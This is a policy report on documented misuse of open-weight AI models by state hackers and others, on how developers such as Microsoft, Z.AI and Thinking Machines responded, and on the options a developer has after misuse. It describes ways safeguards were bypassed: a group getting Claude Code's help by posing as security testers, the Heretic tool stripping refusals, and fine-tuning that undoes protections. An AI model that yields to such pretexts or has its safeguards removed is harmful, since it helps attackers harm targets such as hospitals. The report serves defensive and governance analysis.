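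In August 2026, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported wider use of DeepSeek. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated news story, TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese government. One group used DeepSeek to write code for exploiting security flaws, and another used it to collect internet addresses. The researchers said a group that attacked a Taiwanese company's email system "likely" used DeepSeek. The story does not specify whether the groups used DeepSeek's own service or private copies, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

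TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. AI may well have contributed, but the groups could also have hired more people or received new orders, and TeamT5 may have become better at detecting their attacks.

### Who found the misuse, and how

The table compares the five cases. Its certainty ratings, except CERT-UA's "moderate", reflect how directly the evidence identifies the model and its users.

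| Case | Model and where it ran | Who found it, and from what | Certainty | When the developer learned | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, on Hugging Face's hosted service | CERT-UA, from reported emails and the malware's code; Google separately | Model high, link to APT28 moderate | Unclear | No response in the accounts by SSSCIP and Simonovich |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | A 13-billion-parameter Llama; location not stated | Reuters, from an academic paper | Model family and researchers high, practical use unconfirmed | Unclear, but no later than Reuters' questions | Meta called military use unauthorised |
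| Chinese influence operations, 2026 | DeepSeek and other models, on private machines | OpenAI, from status reports that a user edited in ChatGPT | Moderate, since it rests on the user's reports | Unclear | Unknown |
| Zhuhai hacker, 2026 | DeepSeek, through the company's own API | Unit 42, from files exposed by accident | High, but no model version | Unclear | Unknown |
| State-affiliated hackers, 2026 | DeepSeek; location not stated | TeamT5, from scripts and logs | Varies by group | Unclear, but no later than the request for comment | DeepSeek did not respond |

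Outsiders made all five discoveries. They included a government agency, a news agency, two security companies and a rival AI developer. The discoveries depended heavily on what the users revealed by publishing a paper, sending the malware to victims, uploading reports to ChatGPT or leaving a server open. A more careful group could have avoided most of these mistakes.

Five well-publicised cases are not enough to show that developers rarely find misuse themselves. If DeepSeek closes a hacker's account and tells nobody, outsiders have nothing to report. Developers of closed models sometimes publish such discoveries. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool against 30 organisations.

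Three of the five reports name DeepSeek but not the model version, which limits what the company could learn from them. DeepSeek has published several models, and to fix a weakness, a developer needs to know which one the attackers used and whether they had altered it.

### Whether hosted use was easier to detect

In the two cases that clearly involved a hosted open-weight model, a company other than the attacker handled every request, but neither case provides evidence that the host was the first to notice the misuse. A host has the means to detect misuse, but it still has to look for it and recognise it.

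Hosting Qwen on Hugging Face made LAMEHUG easier for outsiders to trace. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server, CERT-UA would have seen the malware contacting an unfamiliar machine and might never have learned which model was on it. Hugging Face could also disrupt the attack by cancelling the tokens, which would stop the malware from getting new commands from Qwen.

The attackers could not realistically have hidden the model inside the malware. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and even at 4 bits it takes up about 16 gigabytes, far too much for an email attachment. But they could have rented a server to run it on, and a group with more experience or more to lose might do so.

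The influence operation shows how hard it is to detect private use. OpenAI could not see the requests to the local models and learned of them only because someone described them in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people running such operations may use different models at different stages. Developers of closed models may therefore be among the best sources of information about private use of open models, as long as users keep doing part of their work on hosted services.

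Even when investigators identify a model, several companies and countries may share responsibility for it. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass between many parties in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish accountability. In the LAMEHUG case, suspected Russian hackers used a Chinese company's model, hosted by another company, to attack officials in Ukraine.

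### Misuse that never becomes a named incident

People who misuse a model on a private machine leave little evidence of which model they used. A victim of fraud may have the scammer's emails but no way to tell what wrote them. TeamT5 could not always identify the model even when it had studied the hackers closely. Published incidents are therefore a biased sample of misuse.

Suppose people misuse a model 1,000 times in a year, 200 times through hosted services and 800 times on private machines. If investigators identify the model in 5 percent of the hosted cases and 0.5 percent of the private ones, they will identify it in about ten hosted cases and four private ones. Private machines would then account for 80 percent of the misuse but only 29 percent of the reports. At the same 0.5 percent rate, and if the cases were independent, there would be about a 61 percent chance that 100 private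 cases produced no reports. A developer that had heard of no private misuse would therefore have little reason to conclude that there was none.

Sexual images of children are probably the most serious example of this bias. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images with AI. Casper and colleagues say the same, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, and other sources. Neither paper names a particular model, so this misuse has no row in the table. Police may find thousands of images on an offender's computer without establishing which base model and adapters produced them.

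A list of named incidents also reflects who investigates and publishes. Security companies study hackers who attack governments and businesses, and they have a commercial reason to publicise what they find. They are much less likely to study or report on people who use a private model to harass a former partner. The prominence of Russian and Chinese hackers in the table is therefore poor evidence that they account for most misuse.

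Reports can also include harm that did not happen. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* reports that the security company ESET initially mistook PromptLock, a ransomware prototype made by researchers at New York University, for an active threat. A count of incidents based on early headlines could have included this prototype as a real attack.

### Whether the model made the harm possible

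To judge how much an open-weight model contributed, investigators would need to know what its users could have done without it. They might have used another open-weight model, a closed one or no AI at all. The named model does not appear to have been necessary for the harm in the LAMEHUG and Zhuhai cases. LAMEHUG's developers could have written the commands themselves, and the Zhuhai hacker's confirmed thefts came from manual work.

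The local models' role in the influence operation is less clear, because OpenAI's evidence does not show how much of the work they did. The operation went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and access to local models may have made the refusal easier to ignore. But an organisation with hundreds of staff could probably have planned and written much of the campaign without AI.

TeamT5 makes a better case that DeepSeek matters to hackers. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, says they prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards against hacking, while the safeguards on Western models take much more effort to bypass. One group still got Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese company's systems by posing as an engineer running security tests. If DeepSeek became unavailable, some hackers would probably switch to closed models and spend more time getting around the safeguards.

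TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese open-weight model, and believes hackers find it too expensive to run. This fits the high cost of hardware for large models, but TeamT5 may also have missed some cases.

A model that gives attackers no new abilities can still increase harm by saving them time. A group that spends half as long preparing each attack can carry out twice as many. Showing that a particular model had this effect would require records of how long the group's work took before and after it adopted the model, and none of the five reports provides them.

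## Cases in which a developer withdrew a model or changed a later release

Investigators have linked open-weight models to hacking, military research and propaganda in five documented cases, but none is known to have changed a later release. Microsoft did respond to misuse of its speech model VibeVoice in 2025. In 2026, Z.AI and Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, set out more cautious ways of publishing weights, but both were responding to model capabilities rather than misuse.

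### What counts as a response to misuse

Developers withdraw and restrict models for many reasons. A decision counts here as a response to misuse only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone observed the misuse before the developer made the decision.
- The developer then withdrew the model or changed a later one.
- The developer, or a record of its decisions, connects the two.

The link is "shown" if a case meets all three conditions. It is "plausible" if the order of events fits and the change makes sense as a response to the misuse, but the developer has not connected the two. Otherwise it is "not shown", though misuse may have played a part that the developer did not disclose.

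OpenAI's reversal of its GPT-4o update would fail the first condition, because testers had found a fault in the model, not misuse by users. Meta's record with Llama fails the third. Meta called Chinese military use of Llama unauthorised in 2024, but in 2026 it published Muse Glimmer under a licence that does not ban such use, so the military project did not lead Meta to tighten its terms.

The timing of a change is not enough to show that misuse prompted it. Suppose a developer publishes an image model in January, a newspaper reports in March that people are using it to make fake nudes, and the June version cannot generate nudity. The developer may have been responding to the report, but it may also have filtered the new training data in February, before the report appeared, or wanted a product it could sell to schools.

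Identifying these cases depends on what developers disclose. A company's lawyers may advise it not to admit that its model caused harm, so a response to misuse can look like an ordinary product change. A company might also cite misuse to avoid admitting to a technical or legal problem. And if an incident persuades a developer not to publish its next model, outsiders may never learn of that decision.

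### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a text-to-speech model, on 25 August 2025. It imitates voices from recordings the user supplies, and can turn a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. It can therefore produce a convincing podcast, or a recording of a real person saying something they never said.

Microsoft had anticipated misuse of VibeVoice. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* describes restrictions on using it for impersonation, disinformation and real-time deepfakes. The company also added an audible statement that AI had made the recording, and a hidden watermark.

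Microsoft withdrew the code for its VibeVoice tool in 2025. In a notice on the project's GitHub page (*VibeVoice*, 2025), dated 5 September, 11 days after the release, the company said it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It gave its commitment to responsible AI as the reason for the withdrawal. Because Microsoft itself connected the two events, the notice is evidence that the misuse led to the withdrawal.

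All of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which did not describe the uses, say how many it had found, or name anyone harmed by them. The wording of its notice could cover impersonation, but also a harmless commercial product, because Microsoft intended the model only for research and development.

Microsoft also did not explain how it learned of the misuse. It may have done so by logging requests in hashed form to detect patterns of abuse, which *vibevoice-models*, a Hugging Face page that offers copies of the models, lists among Microsoft's safeguards. The page's owner describes the safeguards as built into the weights, but the logging cannot be, because a file of weights does not send anything back to its developer. Microsoft could have logged requests to a service it ran itself, such as an online demonstration. It could also have seen recordings that people posted publicly.

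Microsoft has changed the notice since September. In a version from about December 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident". By the spring of 2026, Microsoft said in the entry under the same date that it had removed the text-to-speech code. The company seems to have made a temporary measure permanent without announcing when or why.

### What the withdrawal left available

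Microsoft did not withdraw every part of the model, and other people kept most of what it did withdraw.

| Part | Microsoft's action | Availability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the speech model | Removed | Volunteers host a copy |
| Weights of the large version, with 7 billion parameters | Removed from its Hugging Face page | Several people have posted copies |
| Weights of the small version, with 1.5 billion parameters | Left online | Microsoft's project page still linked to them in 2026 |
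| Online demonstration | Disabled | No longer available from Microsoft |

The third row is the most surprising, because the small version also imitates voices and Microsoft's reason for removing the code applies equally to it. Microsoft has not explained why it treated the two versions differently. It may have judged the large version more dangerous because its speech was more convincing, or it may have expected the weights to be of little use without the code.

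*vibevoice-models* dates the surviving copy of the large version to 4 September, and the page's owner says Microsoft removed the original the next day. Volunteers' records differ by a day on the removal date, so the copy may have been made in response. Someone saved it less than two weeks after the model became public.

Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets people redistribute the files. Copyright infringement would have been the easiest legal argument against these copies, but the licence made it hard for Microsoft to claim. *VibeVoice 7B*, another Hugging Face page with the large model's weights, was online in May 2026. Its owner had obtained the weights from ModelScope and cites the licence as permission to share them. A hub could still remove the copies under its own rules.

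The withdrawal probably affected newcomers more than existing users. Someone who found VibeVoice through Microsoft after September could no longer try it in a browser or follow the official instructions to run it. They would have had to find the volunteers' code first. Nobody appears to have measured how many people gave up.

### The restricted voices in Microsoft's next speech model

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model that converts text to speech as the text arrives. Users could not choose a voice simply by supplying a recording of it, as they could with the earlier model.

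VibeVoice uses an acoustic tokenizer to convert a recording into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the voice. The model then generates speech to match those numbers. Microsoft supplied the new model with ready-made embeddings for a fixed set of voices. According to a copy of the model card posted on Hugging Face as Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company removed the acoustic tokenizer to stop users from creating their own embeddings. It presumably removed only the half that encodes recordings, because the model still has to turn numbers back into sound.

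Anyone who wanted a custom voice had to ask Microsoft's team. The company did not say what checks it would make, such as whether it would require the speaker's consent. Later in December it added experimental voices in nine languages and 11 styles of English, which gave users more choice without letting them copy a particular person's voice.

Only the restriction on voices was new. The first model already had the audible statement and the watermark, so they are not evidence of a response. The restriction addressed the most obvious way to abuse the first model, and it came three months after Microsoft had found unwelcome uses. Microsoft said it supplied voices in this form to "mitigate deepfake risks" and to make the model start speaking sooner. It did not mention the events of September, although its notice about them was still on the same page.

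Microsoft might have restricted the voices in *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* even without the earlier misuse. The model produces its first sound after about 300 milliseconds, fast enough for a live conversation. A fraudster could use such a model to impersonate a relative on the telephone, which is harder with a tool designed to produce long recordings. Microsoft had already barred real-time deepfakes when it launched the first model, before it reported any misuse.

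The link between the misuse and the restricted voices is therefore plausible. It would be confirmed if Microsoft had stated in the model card that it removed the component because of the September findings.

A fraudster can also easily avoid the restriction by using the earlier model, which still accepts recordings and is still available to download. Changing a later release prevents misuse only to the extent that the new model offers something the old one did not. The new model's advantage is mainly speed, so Microsoft may have made live impersonation harder than it would otherwise have been while doing little to prevent recorded fakes.

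### Z.AI's two-week delay for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The company published the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Baptista and Chen, reporting on the announcement for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Wagner is well informed but not independent, since Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI.

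Z.AI's reason for the delay was the model's skill at hacking. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company says this skill "developed faster than we expected" and compares the model with its predecessor, GLM-5.2:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find security flaws and confirm that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks that use real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
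| ExploitGym, two hours | Complete attack-development tasks, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Complete attack-development tasks, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The model became modestly better at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them. Defenders need to find flaws in order to repair them. Exploiting flaws is useful for authorised testing, but attackers also need this skill to break in. Z.AI ran these tests itself, and nobody had independently verified the results when Baptista and Chen reported them.

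Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.AI intended this skill but did not plan the model's improvement in building attacks.

### Whether misuse of GLM-5.2 played a part

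GLM-5.2 had already caused concern. About a week after the model's release in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that it performed about as well as leading American models on security tests. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February.

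Both findings concern what GLM-5.2 could do on tests. They may have influenced Z.AI, but they are not evidence that anyone had misused the model. In the best-known security work with GLM-5.2, Hugging Face used it defensively, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

An automated attack on Taiwan's government came to light in the week of the announcement. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in the attack. Axios does not connect it to a GLM model, and Z.AI is not reported to have cited it. Z.AI's statements clearly link the delay to measured capability, but the reporting does not show a link to observed misuse.

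A developer that waits for misuse before restricting an open-weight model will always be at least one release late. Z.AI's delay was a response to a warning it received while it could still act.

### What Z.AI gained from two weeks

The delay gave Z.AI and its partners time to test the model and use it for defence before attackers could download it. Z.AI claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, according to Axios. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Whether two weeks was long enough depends on how many of these flaws the maintainers had repaired by 28 August, which the count of flaws found does not show.

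It is also unclear whether Z.AI changed the model in response to the tests. The card lists the same scores for CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym that Z.AI announced on 14 August. Either the company published essentially the same weights, or it changed them and did not rerun those benchmarks. The card contains no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what Z.AI looked for or what result would have led it to wait longer.

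Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI also planned to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and reserve its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. These safeguards work only on Z.AI's own servers, and the company acknowledged that it could not control copies of the model that people downloaded.

The model spread quickly. By early September, its Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Even at 4 bits per weight, the 753-billion-parameter model would take up about 377 gigabytes, far too much for a personal computer.

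Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all the improvement came from further training. While Z.AI held back the GLM-5.3 weights, a well-resourced group could therefore have started from GLM-5.2 and tried to train similar skills into it. The group would have needed Z.AI's methods or equally good ones, along with a large collection of practice tasks, so Z.AI still withheld something valuable by delaying the release.

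Other evidence suggests that the danger from open-weight models was smaller than the benchmarks implied. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British government test of Kimi K3 in July. The most serious outcome was running arbitrary code on a target, which Kimi K3 did in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. But this is only weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Z.AI's tests, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3.

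### Thinking Machines' proposal for staged release

Thinking Machines published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face at launch and that the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, would follow after testing. At the end of the month, the company explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

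The company would first give a limited group access to a model through an API. It could then open a monitored service to the public, let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and eventually publish the weights. Each step would depend on evidence about the model and on whether defenders were ready for it. A model could stay at one stage indefinitely, or move on later because the world was better prepared.

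Thinking Machines bases its argument on the capabilities it expects models to have. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that, according to Anthropic, found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks. The company asks what would happen if everyone could download a similar model. It does not cite any case in which people misused an open-weight model.

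Under the proposal, misuse does affect future decisions. One purpose of the monitored public stage is to let the developer see patterns of misuse before giving up control. Casper and colleagues also point out this advantage of staged release.

The VibeVoice case suggests that even a short period of monitored access before a model is published could reveal misuse. Microsoft found uses it objected to within 11 days of release. If it had offered the model only through a monitored service for the first two weeks, it might have found the same uses and never published the voice encoder. However, people who intend to commit fraud would be more careful on a service that they knew Microsoft was watching, so two weeks without detected misuse would not show that a model was safe to publish.

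### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines assessed whether publishing Inkling would add materially to the risk from models already available to download. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that it could publish the weights.

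This is a sensible way to judge a single release. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding Inkling protects nobody and keeps its benefits from everyone else. The fine-tuning test also makes the comparison fairer because it evaluates the model as a determined attacker would use it.

The method is less reliable over a series of releases. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If developers treated gains of up to 8 points on ExploitBench as immaterial, four releases that each gained 8 points would raise the score from GLM-5.2's 24.4 percent to 56.4 percent, slightly above GLM-5.3's. No developer would have had a reason to stop, although about the same increase in one step led Z.AI to delay.

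GLM-5.3 also raised the baseline against which other models are compared. Since 28 August, a developer with an equally capable model has been able to say that similar hacking skills are already available to download, which it could not have said before. One developer's release can therefore make another's caution pointless, whether or not anyone has misused either model.

Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what changes would pause a release, but it promises a more detailed framework. Until it publishes one, nobody can say whether a given amount of misuse during the monitored stage would keep a model closed.

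The company is also studying whether it can leave dangerous skills out of a model without making the model less useful. The company suggests that some knowledge, especially in biology, comes from particular documents that a developer could remove from the training data. If that works, a developer could respond to misuse by publishing a replacement model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, instead of one that refuses to share it.

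Hacking is a harder case because, according to Casper and colleagues, it is unclear whether filtering can separate offensive skills from closely related defensive ones. GLM-5.3 does not settle the question. Its ability to build attacks grew more than expected, but Z.AI had trained it in the related skill of looking for flaws.

### Commercial motives as a rival explanation

A company can also benefit commercially from caution. Delaying publishing the weights lets it sell access in the meantime, and calling its model dangerous also advertises how capable the model is.

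| Decision | Evidence of earlier misuse | Main rival explanation | Link to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft withdraws VibeVoice code, 2025 | Microsoft reported it | Protecting its reputation | Shown |
| Microsoft restricts voices in the next model, 2025 | The same report | Speed, and the separate risk of live impersonation | Plausible |
| Thinking Machines proposes staged release, 2026 | None cited | Expected capability; demand for its hosted service | Not shown |
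| Z.AI delays GLM-5.3's weights, 2026 | None cited | Measured capability; two weeks of exclusive sales | Not shown |

Commercial motives give little reason to doubt Microsoft's account of the withdrawal. VibeVoice was free, so removing it brought the company no obvious income. Microsoft may well have worried about being named in stories about deepfakes, but that worry would also have resulted from the misuse.

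Thinking Machines has a more direct interest in delaying the release of weights. Its main product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune models that the company hosts, and hosted fine-tuning is one of the stages it recommends before publishing weights. The longer a model stays at that stage, the longer customers need a service like Tinker to fine-tune it. The company made Inkling's weights available from the start, but Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company gave up less by publishing it than it would with a stronger successor.

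Z.AI sold access to GLM-5.3 throughout the two-week delay, when nobody else could host the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, subscriptions cost between $18 and $168 a month, and customers could also pay for the API. Selling access is compatible with a genuine concern for safety, because Z.AI's framework recommends a monitored service while a developer decides whether to publish. Two weeks was also a short time to keep a monopoly if money was the main aim.

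While the company was still holding back the weights of GLM-5.3, it published those of a smaller model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. Flash may have been much weaker at hacking, which would explain why the company treated it less cautiously.

The new licence for the full model is harder to explain as a response to misuse. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence. IT之家 reports that the GLM-5.3 licence requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on the licence, adds that Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Companies are exempt if they build the model into a specific product or only pass requests to another host.

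Reviewing the largest hosts could improve safety, since they would serve the most customers. But they are also the best able to monitor abuse and the most serious competitors to Z.AI's own paid service. A small host that ignored abuse entirely would not have to undergo a review. If Z.AI had written the clause mainly to prevent misuse, it would have had more reason to ask every host, whatever its revenue, to monitor requests and close abusive accounts.

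## What a developer can do after serious misuse is found

Holding back or changing the next model does nothing for people whom attackers are already targeting with the current one. A developer that learns of serious misuse has other options, but most require help from others.

According to *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the developer of a hosted model can block users, limit how often they send requests, disable features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper calls these restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models, so the developer has to persuade others to act outside its own service or help the targets of misuse defend themselves.

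The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a developer that already knows whom to call.

| Option | Whose cooperation it needs | Speed | Copies it leaves untouched | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the report and preserve evidence | Whoever reported it; hubs and hosts for logs | Hours to days | All | Hosts may keep private requests for longer |
| Notify authorities and likely victims | Police, cyber agencies, the victims | Hours | All | Small, unless the notice accuses the wrong customer |
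| Publish a warning and signs of the misuse | Defenders who act on it | A day to a week | All | False alarms and overly broad blocking |
| Ask hubs to remove files | Each hub | Hours to weeks | Private copies and those on other sites | Researchers lose the file; software that downloads it breaks |
| Ask hosts to block a customer or model | Each host | Minutes to days | Private copies and those on other hosts | Blocking a model interrupts all its customers |
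| Issue a safer version and retire the old one | Users who agree to switch | Weeks to months | Every copy whose user does not switch | Companies must retest their products |
| End a licence or sue | Courts, and a defendant someone can identify | Days for a notice, months or years for a judgment | Copies held by anyone who ignores the notice or is outside the case | Researchers may fear being sued |
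| Fund or release defensive tools | Defenders with time to install them | Days for a detection rule, months for network repairs | All | Staff time and false alarms |
| Hold or redesign the next model | None | Same day to hold, months to redesign | All existing copies | A longer wait, and perhaps a less useful model |

### Checking the report and warning the targets

A developer should check a report of misuse before acting on it, because early accounts can be wrong, as ESET's account of PromptLock was. The developer needs the derivative model's file or hash, the dates of the attack, and logs that connect the model to the attack. With the file, the developer can compare weights to confirm the model's origin, but it still depends on investigators for evidence of the attack.

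Preserving evidence should come before any takedown. If a hub deletes the derivative's page first, investigators may lose the uploader's name, the instructions for using the model and the links to other copies. The developer can save the public page itself, but only the hub and the host can save their own logs. A model that makes sexual images of children needs different handling, because the developer may have no lawful way to copy or test it.

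An inference host's logs may show which organisations an attacker has probed but not yet entered, so that the host or the authorities can warn those organisations directly. Closed developers also have usage records they can act on. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. When attackers run a model privately, nobody has such a list of accounts or targets.

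A public warning can help wherever the model runs, because it describes the attack. It might list the internet addresses the attackers use, the hashes of their malware, or the commands they often run. A hospital can look for these without knowing which model wrote the malware. The warning should be specific, because a hospital that blocks an inference host's whole service could also disable its own software that relies on it. The developer should also consider leaving out the derivative's name, at least until hubs have removed the model, to avoid advertising it to other criminals.

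### Asking hubs and hosts to act

A takedown can discourage newcomers, but it is unlikely to remove every copy. The developer may get more copies removed by sending hubs the hashes of all the copies it has found instead of a link to one page. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others online.

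The developer usually has less reason to remove its original model. Attackers who already have a working derivative do not need the original, while thousands of lawful products may download it automatically. Removing it makes more sense if the original is dangerous without modification and few people have a copy.

An inference host can suspend only the customer who is misusing the model. That customer may return under another name, so the host also needs to look for related accounts. Blocking the model stops the customer from using it on that host, but also cuts off everyone else who uses it there. The developer cannot force a host to take either step unless a contract or licence gives it that power.

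### Issuing a safer version

Releasing a safer replacement works best when the flaw also hurts honest users, because they then have a reason to switch. It gives criminals who like the old model no reason to stop using it.

A replacement that merely refuses more requests may not stay safe for long. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a test of Heretic, a free program that removes refusals. Reporters used it to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If the replacement is also more capable than the old model, releasing it may make attackers more capable too.

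Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data looks more durable. Research involving the UK AI Security Institute found that this could be over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later. However, Tse and colleagues point out that a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool or a document. For example, an attacker could give the filtered model a hacking manual.

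### Ending a licence or going to court

Meta's Llama licence lets the company end the agreement if a user breaks its terms. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. A sample licence in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) would also let the licensor disable the software through built-in instructions, demand written proof that the user had destroyed every copy, and notify everyone affected. But ordinary weights contain no instructions that could disable the model, and a group that attacks hospitals is unlikely to be truthful about whether it has destroyed its copies.

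The licence may also be hard to enforce in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect model weights. If the developer owns no copyright, it may have nothing to license. It could sue for breach of contract instead, but US courts may reject a contract that restricts copying something that copyright law leaves people free to copy. A contract also binds only people who agreed to it, so someone who got the model from a friend might not be bound.

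A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 gives the developer even less to enforce, and a separate usage policy may not help. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains that Apache 2.0 does not require users to accept it and already sets out all the conditions for redistribution, which leaves no room for further limits on use.

No developer had sued to enforce its model's terms when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, even though Stable Diffusion's licence prohibited harassment and people openly used the model to make nonconsensual intimate images. They accept that lawsuits are expensive but doubt that cost is the main obstacle, because many developers can afford lawyers. Public authorities can sue without relying on a licence, as San Francisco's City Attorney did against the owners of websites that used open models to make such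 images.

Terminating the licence is probably most useful against an identifiable business, such as a host that keeps serving the derivative after a warning. The business has customers and a reputation to protect, so it may comply before a court decides whether the licence is valid. California's AI Transparency Act requires a covered provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to label its output. That rule would not apply to other misuse, such as an attack on a hospital, if the labelling was left intact.

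Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators prohibit harmful uses directly, partly because private restrictions can deter good-faith research. Under their approach, a hospital's protection also would not depend on which licence a developer chose.

### Helping defenders and holding the next model

Tools for defenders need to suit the people under attack. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson declined to answer Reuters' questions about Meta's responsibility for misuse and how people might report it, but mentioned the company's protection tools for Llama developers. Those tools help a company building a chatbot, but a hospital under attack needs to find intruders and repair its network. A developer could help by paying for security staff or writing detection rules that work with the hospital's existing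 software.

Delaying the next model's release is the only option the developer can carry out entirely by itself. To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, it can train the unreleased model on the same kind of data the attackers used and test it against their derivative, a comparison like the one Thinking Machines made for Inkling. If the unreleased model performed much better, that would be a good reason to wait.

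### Thirty days of attacks through a hosted service

Suppose a national cyber agency tells a developer that someone is using a derivative of the developer's 30-billion-parameter model to break into hospitals. Investigators found the derivative's name and hash in a settings file on a hospital server. Whoever made the derivative removed the model's refusals, trained it on examples of hacking, and posted it on a public hub.

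On day 0, the developer calls the agency back on a number it already has to confirm the report is genuine. It downloads the derivative, checks the hash and compares the weights. The settings file shows that the attackers reach the model through an inference host, so the developer and the agency ask the host to save its logs and suspend the account. Because hospitals are at risk, the host should suspend the account immediately unless the agency can protect the targets another way. This applies even though the agency might prefer to watch the account for a few days to identify its owner. The logs show that the attackers have probed six hospitals but not entered them, and the agency warns those hospitals that evening.

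The developer and the host must also decide whether to block the derivative for everyone. Suppose it has 300 customers, including a security company that tests hospital networks with permission. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using an allowlist in emergencies, so that approved users keep access while others fall back on an older model. The host could approve the security company the same day and check the remaining customers later.

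In week 1, the host finds three more accounts with the same payment details and closes them. The developer sends the hash to other hosts and asks the hub to remove the derivative and any identical copies. The agency publishes the attackers' addresses and the commands they used.

By day 30, the host can report how many accounts it closed and whether it has seen similar requests since. The agency's record of attacks on hospitals is a better guide to whether the response worked, because attackers who stop sending requests to the host may just have moved to a private copy. If the requests have stopped but the attacks have continued, the developer and the agency should assume the attackers are running the model privately. The host can restore the derivative for vetted customers or drop it permanently, depending on how much lawful use it found.

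### The same attacks from private machines

If the settings file points to a copy on a machine the attackers control, the developer can still check the derivative on day 0, but no inference host can suspend an account or supply a list of targets, so the warning becomes the most urgent task. The agency can take addresses and malware hashes from the affected hospitals' logs. The developer can run the derivative against an isolated mock hospital network and record which commands it tries. Defenders can look for the same command patterns, although the attackers may be able to change them by giving the model different instructions.

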